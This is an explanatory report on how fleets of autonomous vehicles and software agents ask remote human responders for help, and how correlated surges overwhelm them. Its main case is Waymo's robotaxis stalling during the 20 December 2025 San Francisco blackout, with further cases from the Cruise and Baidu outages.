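# When many AI systems ask for human help at once

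## How fleets of AI systems ask people for help

An AI system that works without constant supervision, whether it drives a taxi or edits a company's code, sometimes meets a case it cannot resolve by itself. Many operators keep people on call to answer the system's questions so that it can continue working. Since most systems don't need help at any given moment, a few dozen people can serve a fleet of thousands, as long as the questions arrive more or less independently. This arrangement can fail in a correlated surge, a jump in requests caused by many systems meeting the same condition at about the same time.

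The public record is fullest for driverless vehicles. Their operators use the term "remote assistance" for when people at a distance answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written on behalf of the truck company Aurora, gives the example of a driverless truck that might need help at an unusual road closure. Companies have different titles for the people who answer, such as agents, specialists and tacticians, but this report calls them all responders. Much of what outsiders know about responders' work comes from United States Senator Edward J. Markey, who sent questions to seven companies in February 2026 and published their replies.

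### One request from start to finish

*Fleet response* (2024), a description of remote assistance at Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, gives the example of a car that comes to a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an odd pattern. The car's software has detected the cones but cannot tell with enough confidence which lane they close, so it sends that question. An assignment system then looks for a free responder who has passed the test for that type of request.

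The responder sees live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected around the car. Comparing the two lets the responder notice where the software has misread the street. The responder can also rewind the video, which helps when the problem began a few seconds earlier.

A responder often answers with a fact, such as which lane the cones close. The responder can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for it. In one of Waymo's illustrations, a car is on a blocked, narrow street and a truck is trying to get through. Waymo's cars do not normally cross private driveways, but the responder's guidance let this car use one to make room.

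The software then checks the advice against current sensor data and can reject it or delay acting on it. Waymo's letter to Markey, dated 17 February 2026, describes a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car moved once the road was clear. If the software finds no safe way forward, the car stops, and a roadside crew may have to fetch it. Meanwhile, the responder returns to a general pool to take the next request, which may well come from a different vehicle.

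Waymo told Markey that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including the signal's travel in both directions and the time the responder needs to look at the scene and enter a reply. Waymo put the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American sites and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so an overseas responder adds roughly a fifth of a second to the round trip. The responder accounts for nearly all the remaining time, and when many cars ask at once, the wait for a free responder is added to that. Markey had also asked for worst-case figures, but Waymo's letter gives only the average and the medians, which are of little help in judging how long cars wait when many need help at once.

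A bigger gap is how often the vehicles ask for help. All seven companies refused to disclose this, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry. Waymo did say that its requests per mile have fallen materially over time, and that its software settles the vast majority of requests before a responder answers. Without the number of requests and the time each one takes, nobody outside the company can work out utilisation, the share of responders' working capacity that requests take up. It is therefore hard to say how much spare capacity Waymo has on a normal evening.

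### Advice and remote driving

Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a network link. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that a specially trained responder could use to prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour off a fast road and onto the shoulder, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, its responders may take direct control as a last resort, initially at 2 miles per hour or less, and at up to 10 if the car's software grants access.

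The difference matters here mainly because a remote driver has to attend to one vehicle for as long as it moves, whereas a responder who gives advice can be finished in seconds. Delay is also a much bigger problem in remote driving, because the driver is reacting to a slightly old picture of the road. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no comparable threshold exists for remote assistance.

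Markey's staff nonetheless treat Waymo's longer overseas delays as a safety risk. An extra fifth of a second seems unlikely to matter much for a car standing at a junction, though it could if the scene is changing fast and the responder's answer is out of date when it arrives. The companies reply that their software would ignore bad advice. But in at least one case, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a responder. Markey's report doesn't establish whether delay played a part, but the case shows that a responder's mistake can get through the software's checks, so the quality of the answers matters as well as their speed.

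### Requests that hold the vehicle still

The most useful distinction for studying surges is between blocking and non-blocking requests. A system that makes a blocking request does nothing further until someone answers, while one that makes a non-blocking request carries on with whatever it can do.

Waymo's general descriptions are mostly about non-blocking requests, where the car continues to use its own sensor data while it waits for an answer. The street may change in the meantime. For example, a delivery van may pull away, so the car no longer needs an answer. Waymo also told Markey that its cars sometimes send a question as an extra check, even when the software could confidently proceed. A slow answer to such a question matters little.

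Dark traffic lights can produce the other kind of request, a confirmation request, in which the system states what it intends to do and asks a person to approve it. In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. In some cases, however, the software first asks a responder to verify that it is safe and appropriate to go, and the car waits at the junction until the responder has dealt with the request. The company's stated reason is caution, since the alternative is a car that enters an intersection when it should not.

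Asking a person to confirm a plan is common elsewhere too. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the car stops safely and sends its proposed plan with its question. The responder approves the plan or suggests another.

Waymo's two accounts, one in which the car keeps working on the problem and one in which it sits and waits, are consistent if blocking depends on the type of request. The company has not said so explicitly, and the documents it gave the regulator and the senator don't list which types block. Non-blocking requests tend to drop out of the backlog of unanswered requests without anyone's help, but a blocking request stays there until a responder reaches it, and the car may be standing in a traffic lane all that time. Waiting five seconds for an answer is a reasonable precaution, but waiting five minutes probably isn't.

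AI software agents are programs that carry out tasks on a computer, such as changing code or issuing refunds. They ask people for help through approval prompts and escalations. An approval prompt is typically a blocking request, meaning that the agent stops before a risky step until a person allows it. An escalation hands a case to a person because the agent cannot finish it or is not allowed to. Whether requests from many agents go to the same few people depends on how each company routes them.

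### Seventy responders, three thousand cars

Waymo has published one figure for its responders, and the press has reported it in two ways. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company told a San Francisco hearing in March 2026 that it "employs" 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. Later that year, Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* also said that the whole fleet relies on just 70 people. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) instead reported that approximately 70 are on duty at any given time.

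Axios was right, according to the letter to Markey, in which Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, put the number at approximately 70 "on duty worldwide" at any given time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post published the same day, uses the same wording. Neither gives the total number of workers, but the letter allows a rough estimate. Its sample shifts are nine hours long and three of them cover a day, so keeping 70 people on duty takes about 210 people daily. If each works five days a week, the total is nearly 300. This estimate could be well off because the letter does not give the number of people on each shift, but the total must exceed 70 if 70 are on duty around the clock.

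The number of responders on duty matters most in a surge, at least for the first minutes. There are about 43 vehicles for each responder on duty. The actual load is lighter, because some of the fleet is always charging or parked, and less even, because the 70 responders do not all do the same work. They include the Event Response Team, senior staff who deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing. Responders may answer only the types of request they are certified for, and the tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to proposing a path around an obstacle. It is not public how many of the 70 could approve a crossing at a dark junction.

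The responders work from four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half the responders are in the United States, including the entire Event Response Team.

The fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles by 19 October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives a range of 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas. Waymo wants to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

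The February count of responders appears to be the latest that Waymo has published, so the current ratio is unknown. If 70 were still on duty, each would now have about 57 vehicles, and keeping February's ratio for 20,000 vehicles would take around 470 responders. Waymo does not expect to need that many. It argues that requests grow more slowly than miles driven, because the software keeps improving, and that staffing will follow requests. This is plausible for ordinary days but less reassuring for an event that makes most of the cars in one city request help at once, since a larger fleet puts more cars on the affected streets.

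### Why one pool serves every city

A Waymo responder who has just helped a car in Phoenix may next help one in Los Angeles, because Waymo does not assign responders to particular cities. If one response centre goes down, its work moves automatically to another. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also runs several centres and can transfer sessions between them when one gets busy.

Waymo's letter presents the spread of sites as protection against outages and attacks. Almost any operator would also have an economic reason to share staff across cities and time zones. Separate teams for Phoenix and San Francisco would each need enough people for their own city's busiest minutes, and most of those people would have little to do for the rest of the day. A badly parked truck in one city is unrelated to a burst water main in the other, so the busy minutes seldom coincide, and a shared pool needs less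 spare capacity than the two teams would need in total. Staff in the Philippines can also cover part of the American night shift during their normal working day, since midnight in San Francisco is mid-afternoon there.

Waymo also forecasts demand by city, time of day and expected trips, and staffs accordingly. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told the San Francisco hearing that the company can bring in more people when demand rises, though a colleague could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

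All of the saving depends on the systems asking for help independently of one another. It disappears when a common cause, meaning one event or shared component, makes many of them ask at once. The four sites do not help much with this, because they protect against losing responders, and the problem here is many cars asking at once. A forecast based on ordinary evenings also misses a district-wide power cut like the one in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo cars waited at unlit signals for a responder to confirm that they could go.

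## The San Francisco power outage of 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune reported that 130,000 homes and businesses lost electricity. Traffic lights went dark across the affected districts, where Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis operating. By evening, many of the robotaxis were stopped in the road with their hazard lights blinking.

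The best evidence about the outage is in two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo answered the commission's questions on 30 January 2026. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it wrote with the city's emergency managers, police and fire department. Neither side was neutral, since Waymo was arguing that the outage raised no safety issues for the commission to take up in that proceeding, and the city wanted mandatory emergency plans and more data from operators. Their timelines are fairly consistent, but some of their counts conflict.

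### From noon to midnight

Waymo says the first traffic lights went dark at about noon, but the main blackout seems to have started later. The fire department sent its first crew to the burning substation at 2:18 PM, and Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) put the start of the blackout at 2:30 PM in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, an article for The San Francisco Standard. The lights that failed at noon presumably did so in smaller, earlier outages, though neither filing explains why they went dark. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the "initial hours" of the outage, but about two of those hours were probably before most of the lights went out.

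Even so, the cars seem to have handled the main blackout for some time after it began. Responders usually answered their confirmation requests promptly. At about 3 PM, Waymo began to call some cars back to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At 4 PM, the company's press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that the service was still running, according to a Chronicle story that the trade publication Mass Transit ran as *CA* (2026).

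City officials do not share Waymo's judgement that there were no "notable issues" before 5 PM. The first fire crew at the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic at 2:20 PM. Soon after the blackout began, someone called 311, the city's non-emergency line, about a robotaxi stopped at a dark traffic light at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing of the city's supervisors in March that trouble with the fleet started "almost immediately", as The Voice of San Francisco reported. These may have been isolated cases, and the car at the substation had stopped beside a fire, so it may not have been waiting for an answer.

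At about 5 PM, confirmation requests began to "markedly exceed" their usual volume. Responders took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions for replies. Waymo has not fully explained why this happened only two and a half hours into the blackout. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the supervisors that, as the outage continued into the evening, its scale had combined with the software's caution at fully dark junctions. The sun set just before 5 PM that day, and Joseph Augusto, a rideshare driver, described heavy rain. Darkness, rain and evening traffic could all have lowered the software's confidence in its perception, but Waymo has published nothing that would test this.

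Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM, nearly an hour after the surge began. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the supervisors that the company did not pause the service immediately because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

Mayor Daniel Lurie may have hastened Waymo's decision to suspend service. At 5:46 PM, he texted Tekedra Mawakana, the company's co-chief executive, about a car that was blocking a fire truck. He later told reporters that he had phoned her and asked the company to get its cars off the road immediately. The Chronicle obtained the text messages but not the details of the call, so it is unclear whether Waymo had already made the decision when he phoned.

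The city's reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after the suspension. Suspending the taxi service prevented new trips but left the cars where they were, and cars bound for a depot or a parking place still had to get through streets without working signals. In a blog post three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo said it had told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to depots in waves. Some people may also have reported blockages long after they started.

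At 8:24 PM, Mawakana told the mayor that "all locations are clear". She added that Waymo's teams had cleared them before 7 PM and were still finding new ones. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell counted 20 complaints to 311 about Waymo cars impeding traffic between 4:30 PM and just after 10 PM. The service resumed on Sunday, except in limited areas that still had no power.

### What each number counts

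Waymo and the city have each published figures for the day, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent any time driving in the outage area | Noon to 11 PM | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stoppage events involving those cars in the outage area | Noon to 11 PM | Waymo |
| Over 96% | Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | Noon to 11 PM | Waymo |
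| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed | Saturday 20 December | Waymo |
| 42 | Separate incidents involving automated vehicles in the city's records | 2 PM to midnight | SFMTA |
| 6 | The same kind of incident one week earlier | Saturday 13 December | SFMTA |

The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle "cannot proceed" without outside assistance, which may be no more than an answer from a responder. A car that waited two and a half minutes for a confirmation and then drove off counts as one event, and so does a car that sat in a junction until a crew towed it away. A car that stopped at four different junctions counts as four events.

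Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area in those eleven hours, an average of 1.9 stops for each car, so some of the 1,593 stops must have been repeat stops by the same cars. The most common mistake about the day is to read the stops as cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its account of the March hearing that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That would also have been more than Waymo's whole fleet in the city, which Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put at about 1,000. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many different cars stopped. It could be most of the 829, or a much smaller group that stopped repeatedly.

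Not every stop involved a dark signal, either. According to Waymo, the total may include cars that stopped because of erratic drivers, congestion caused by the outage, or routine conditions such as a crowded merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. If that vehicle was another Waymo car, the stop could also be an indirect result of the backlog. Waymo also notes that nobody can be certain a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. This is a fair point, but it also suits Waymo, which hasn't published the results of any such review.

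The measure also omits stops shorter than two minutes. Mark Gruberg, a taxi driver who wrote the comments of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), objected that much shorter stops can cause long tailbacks, particularly when the traffic lights are out and drivers don't know whose turn it is. The alliance's members compete with Waymo for passengers, but the objection seems sound, because a robotaxi that hesitates for 90 seconds at a busy junction holds up a lot of people.

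The 7,000 crossings are Waymo's main evidence that its cars usually handled dark signals. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, and each had ended with the car crossing, over three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no stop of two minutes or more. But the crossings cover the whole day, including the hours before the surge, when things went well, so the success rate for the evening alone could be much lower. Waymo also hasn't published how many of the crossings needed a responder's approval, which would be more useful for understanding the backlog.

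SFMTA drew its 42 incidents from calls to 311 and 911 and from reports by fire department leaders and drivers on Muni, the city's bus and light-rail system. It merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out general complaints that gave no location. About a quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle, and a fifth mentioned emergency services. The rise from six incidents to 42 shows that the evening was far from normal, but the count is a poor measure of how many cars stopped because it includes only incidents that somebody reported. SFMTA thinks its records understate the problem because its staff were busy with the emergency.

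### Cars that people had to move

Published figures for manual retrievals are in the low sixties, and most appear to come from a single percentage given by Waymo. Waymo said that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on and the rest ended in manual retrieval. Since 4% of the 1,593 stops is 63.7, there were at most 63 retrievals. SFMTA rounded this up to "as many as 64". SFCTA wrote "at least 63", although 63 is the maximum. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) attributed a figure of more than 60 vehicles to officials. Assuming Waymo would have written "over 97%" if that were true, the real number could be anywhere from 48 to 63.

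Waymo's figure includes retrievals of cars that had parked out of the flow of traffic, and it covers only the period up to 11 PM. Tow truck operators told Axios they had towed Waymo cars for hours before the service resumed on Sunday.

Waymo and the city disagree more seriously about how often emergency crews had to move a car. Waymo was aware of two cases. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which crews documented moving automated vehicles that were obstructing emergency work, buses or general traffic. Both counts could be accurate, because they cover slightly different hours and the city's is not explicitly limited to Waymo. The city's figure is probably the better minimum for the whole evening, since it comes from the crews who moved the vehicles. Carroll told the supervisors that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

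### Delayed emergency crews and buses

The longest delay to an emergency vehicle in the city's records involved an ambulance that dispatchers sent to Natoma Street near 7th Street at 5:14 PM. A disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 PM to ask the company to move the car, and again at 5:55 PM to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA gave no information about the patient.

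Waymo cars also got in the way at two fires. One was the substation fire, where firefighters had to take time from their normal duties to move a Waymo so that more units could get in. This happened well before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot have caused it.

The second fire was in Chinatown, near Saint Louis Alley and Grant Avenue. Dispatchers sent firefighters there at 5:32 PM, and the first unit arrived within four minutes. At 5:32 PM and again at 5:37 PM, the city messaged the robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car fully blocked Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street and held up another unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 PM and was still on hold ten minutes later. The mayor's text message at 5:46 PM appears to have been about the same fire.

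Seven of the city's 42 incidents involved Waymo cars that blocked Muni vehicles, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Muni's controllers mentioned more cases than they recorded. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell quoted a 311 caller who had waited almost 15 minutes to cross one junction because a Waymo car was blocking the bus.

Requests also piled up on the hotline, where emergency dispatchers were the ones waiting. Between roughly 3 and 8 PM, they called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One staff member stayed on a call for 53 minutes. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who co-sponsored the March hearing, contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds that state law requires.

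Dispatchers waited on hold with Waymo's hotline on a day when the city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Most of the 911 calls were unrelated to robotaxis. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slow hotline answers at the hearing to the surge in remote assistance requests. It is unclear how far the hotline and remote assistance shared staff.

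The hotline had been slow before. On 8 June 2025, when the city activated its emergency operations centre, dispatchers called it five times between 3 and 7 PM. They spent 38 minutes on these calls without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. SFMTA mentions no power cut on that day. This suggests the hotline worked poorly even without a citywide blackout, and that Waymo had about six months' warning.

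Waymo's share of the disruption on 20 December is harder to establish. The blackout caused gridlock by itself, and SFMTA concedes that the effects of the stranded cars are difficult to separate from those of the outage. The ambulance and the Chinatown fire are the clearest cases, because dispatchers recorded the times and identified a particular car as the obstruction. Nobody has estimated how much Waymo's cars added to general congestion.

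### Why the cars waited

Waymo attributes the stalled cars to a backlog of confirmation requests. The company had set up the check during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, however, the requests arrived in what the company's blog post called a "concentrated spike", responders fell behind, and cars waiting for approval stayed where they were. Jack Stoddard, a lawyer for Waymo, gave the California Public Utilities Commission the same account on 9 January, as recorded in the commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026).

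Waymo's account is probably right in outline. It fits what the company has disclosed about how confirmation requests work. It is also awkward for the company to admit, since it means the cars stood still because they were waiting for answers, not because the street was impassable. But only Waymo can see how large the backlog was, and it has asked the public to take its word that the backlog was the main problem.

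Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, called it an "operational management failure". He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to be at fault. In his view, Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

Koopman's criticism is compatible with a backlog, but he adds that Waymo's managers could have prevented or shortened it. The timeline partly supports him. Dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 PM, and by then Waymo knew that the outage had reached its own facilities. Suspending service at 3 PM would have left far fewer cars on the street at 5 PM. It would also have left some people with few ways to get home, because Muni and the region's rail system had cut back their services. By 5 PM the case for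 suspending was much stronger, but Waymo took almost another hour to do it.

Software and management are harder to separate than Koopman's description suggests. The rule that made cars ask and wait was part of the software's design, and Waymo later changed it. Mass Transit reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company's performance but thought the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to proceed without the extra check. Removing the check would have eliminated the queue, but also any protection the check gave. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance cites social media reports of Waymo cars driving through dark junctions without stopping that evening. These reports are weak evidence, but they describe the kind of mistake that a confirmation is meant to prevent.

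Others have focused on how many people answer. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the government should make operators keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Gruberg said at the January hearing that he doubted any company could have enough remote staff for emergencies, which are unexpected by definition. He wants limits on the number of robotaxis instead.

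Whether Waymo should have foreseen this is also in dispute. The company called the outage "novel". Cummings told Axios that it was not unusual at all, because California loses power all the time. Both are partly right. Waymo had clearly planned for dark traffic signals, and its cars had dealt with them in earlier outages. But it seems not to have planned for hundreds of cars meeting them during the same few hours, even though that follows fairly directly from having a large fleet in one city.

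In the first days after the outage, many people suspected lost connectivity instead. Experts told Axios that the blackout had probably disrupted mobile coverage and cut the cars off from their responders. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School raised the same possibility but labelled it speculation. Waymo appeared to lend this some support on 22 December, when a spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. The blog post a day later and the January filing mentioned only the spike in requests.

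A complete loss of coverage doesn't fit the evidence. Waymo saw the number of requests rise, so the cars could send them, and over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Patchy coverage in some streets is still possible and could have added to the delays in an already slow queue. Waymo has neither withdrawn the spokesperson's statement nor said how large the effect was, which would be useful to know because extra responders can't help a car that cannot reach them.

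Some of the trouble may have been unrelated to confirmations. The Taxi Workers Alliance filed a photograph of at least ten Waymo cars lined up on Broadway in North Beach, where it says a stop sign, not a traffic light, controls traffic. Gruberg has seen Waymo cars fail to enter crowded junctions even when there was room, and he suspects that this contributed. One photograph isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with Waymo's statement that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights.

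Other fleets provide little basis for comparison. Tesla told the commission that its cars in the city, which had human drivers, kept running without interruption. Zoox, which also ran robotaxis there, had no answer ready at the January hearing.

### What Waymo has not disclosed

At that hearing, Waymo refused to say even how many vehicles had stopped. Administrative Law Judge Robert Mason asked whether a raw figure, say 75 vehicles, could really be confidential. Stoddard said that it could. He argued that the number was a trade secret because a competitor might combine it with a map of the traffic signals that had lost power and work out how intensively Waymo uses its fleet. Mason replied that the commission had not yet ruled on such claims. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported sceptical chuckles from the audience.

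Three weeks later, Waymo published the number of stops anyway. It described this as voluntary and still claimed that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports was confidential. The argument for keeping the total confidential now looks weak, because Waymo released the number of cars in the area at the same time, which reveals more about fleet use than the number of stops does. Waymo has a better case for keeping the exact place and time of each stop from its competitors, but the city wants those details most, because they would show whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations or on major bus routes.

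Waymo has not published the most important figures for understanding the backlog. As the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance pointed out, the company has not disclosed the number of confirmation requests, the "longer than typical" response times, or the number of cars that stalled at dark signals while they waited. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. It has not published the number of responders on duty that evening either, and the figure of about 70 dates from February.

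Any estimate of the harm would depend most on how long the stops lasted. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes by definition, so the fleet stood still for at least 53 hours in total. An average of three minutes would bring the total to about 80 hours, most of it a nuisance that other drivers could get around, while an average of 30 minutes would bring it to nearly 800 hours.

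## Why many systems ask at the same moment

Waymo's cars asked for help together on 20 December because they were in the same blackout and followed the same rule about dark junctions. The systems in a fleet usually also share software and depend on the same servers and networks. Shared environments, rules, software or dependencies can each make many systems stop at once, but they don't always produce a surge of requests. Sometimes the fault that stops the machines also prevents them from asking, or leaves them with no question that a person could answer.

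### The blackout and the rule

A shared environment is the most obvious common cause. Self-driving cars in one city face the same power cut, storm or crowd, and the number affected depends mostly on the size of the area and how many cars are in it.

The robotaxis sent requests at dark traffic lights because of a rule that Waymo had introduced when it had far fewer cars. A dark light doesn't lead to a request by itself, since human drivers crossed the same junctions on 20 December without asking anyone for approval.

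The amount of work such a rule creates for responders depends on how many cars follow it at once. Suppose each confirmation takes a responder 20 seconds. Ten cars at dark junctions then create a little over three minutes of work, while 500 cars create almost three hours. Asking when unsure is sensible for each car, so the problem only appears in the total number of requests across the fleet. Stanford CIS raised a related concern about remote assistance that treats each vehicle as independent, since robotaxis that block one another may need help in a particular order.

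The surge on 20 December therefore had at least two causes, and removing either would have prevented it. Waymo can't prevent power cuts, but it can change the rule or the information the rule uses. In its January filing, Waymo said it could now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests about dark signals.

### Identical copies and one threshold

Software that asks for help when it is unsure needs a rule for when to ask. In a simple version, the software gives its reading of a junction a confidence score between 0 and 1 and asks a responder whenever the score is below 0.95. On a dry afternoon, the cars score a typical dark junction at 0.97 and drive on. Rain and dusk then lower the score to 0.94. The change is small, but every copy of the software has the same threshold, so every car with that score now asks for help.

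Human drivers vary more in how confident they need to be before they cross. Suppose the confidence they need is spread evenly between 0.70 and 1.00. When confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.94, the share of drivers who hesitate rises from 10% to 20%, while the share of the fleet of identical copies that asks for help rises from zero to 100%. Hesitant drivers also have to sort the problem out alone, so even a city full of them doesn't create a queue for 70 people to answer.

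These numbers are invented, and real fleets are less uniform. Each car's sensors view the junction from a different position and in different traffic, so the scores will differ even when the software is identical. A threshold could still help explain the sudden rise in requests at about 5 PM on 20 December, though Waymo has not described what triggers a request.

A software update could cause a surge. If an operator raised the threshold in the example from 0.95 to 0.98, cars that had crossed at 0.97 on Monday would all ask for help on Tuesday, although nothing on the street had changed. An update that made the software slightly worse at recognising a common object could have the same effect.

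An operator can change the behaviour of many cars at once, so a mistake could spread the same way. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, temporarily reprogrammed its vehicles to make fewer unprotected left turns after a crash in June 2022, according to WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Waymo also updated its whole fleet in response to the blackout. Both changes were meant to make the cars safer or more decisive, and neither is known to have caused a surge in requests for help.

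### Cruise loses contact with its cars

Cruise's 2022 outages in San Francisco are the clearest example of a shared dependency. On the evening of 18 May, the company lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents that WIRED saw. Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the passengers, or use the system that let remote operators steer a stopped car to the side of the road.

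On 28 June, nearly 60 Cruise cars became disabled over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. Up to 20 of them jammed one part of the city. According to an eyewitness account in the AI Incident Database, these cars stood at the corner of Gough and Fulton streets for about two hours. Calvin Hu, a driver caught among Cruise cars near Golden Gate Park that night, told WIRED that he had to drive over the median kerb to get out.

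In both events, cars failed simultaneously, but neither event is documented as a surge of requests. The 18 May event differed most from Waymo's blackout because the operators were cut off from every car, so having twice as many operators would not have helped. S&P Global's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* says that Cruise recovered the cars in the June event through a combination of remote assistance and manual retrieval, so remote operators were able to help with at least some of them.

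A lost connection can also cause a surge of requests when it returns. If 60 cars stop while they are out of contact, all 60 may need someone to look at them in the same few minutes after they reconnect. There is no published count of Cruise's requests, so it isn't possible to tell whether this happened on 28 June.

Cruise spokesperson Tiffany Testo disputed part of this account, saying that the cars stuck on 18 May had been able to move over using fallback systems. The internal documents described them as stopped in the street. In an unsigned letter the same month, an employee told the California Public Utilities Commission that Cruise lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity". One such letter is weak evidence of how often this happened, but two outages within six weeks make the claim more believable.

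The same kind of dependency exists outside driving. If many companies' software agents use one AI model through one provider, an outage at that provider can halt all of them. Whether people then receive many questions at once depends on what the agents do when the model is unavailable.

### The mass stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. The next day, police attributed the stop to a "system failure", according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. That description is too vague to identify a common cause, and the more specific accounts disagree.

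NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says a preliminary investigation found that Baidu's engineers had ordered moving cars to stop in place so the engineers could collect data. Carscoops gives the same explanation, attributing it to an unnamed source. If this is right, the cars all stopped because they received the same central command, which is close to a shared-software failure, though the cause wasn't a faulty update or a changed threshold.

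The other account is that the cars lost their connection. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says that communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform broke down, and that this triggered a rule requiring the cars to stop to reduce risk. If so, Wuhan would be a case of shared dependency, like Cruise. Customer service staff also told passengers that the network was to blame, although staff answering calls during an outage may not know its cause.

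The account of the engineers' command seems somewhat better supported, because the reports trace it to the investigation, while the article on the lost connection gives no source. Neither account is confirmed, and Baidu had not disclosed the cause by 5 September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly restarted in outlying districts.

The number of cars affected is also uncertain. The Standard quotes a traffic police officer as saying at least 100, 凤凰网 gives 80 to 100, and Carscoops gives around 200. Baidu's Wuhan fleet had about 400 cars according to 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), but more than 1,000 according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. The share that stopped could therefore be anywhere from less than a tenth to half. Many cars may have been parked at the time, so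 even the highest figure doesn't show whether the fault reached every car on the road.

The documented requests for help in Wuhan came from passengers. The Republic reports that one passenger's car stopped after a turn and displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button and, according to FintecDaily, reached customer service within seconds. Another passenger, stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, told Chinese media that the SOS button had not worked and that calls from the back-seat screen kept disconnecting. He eventually phoned the police.

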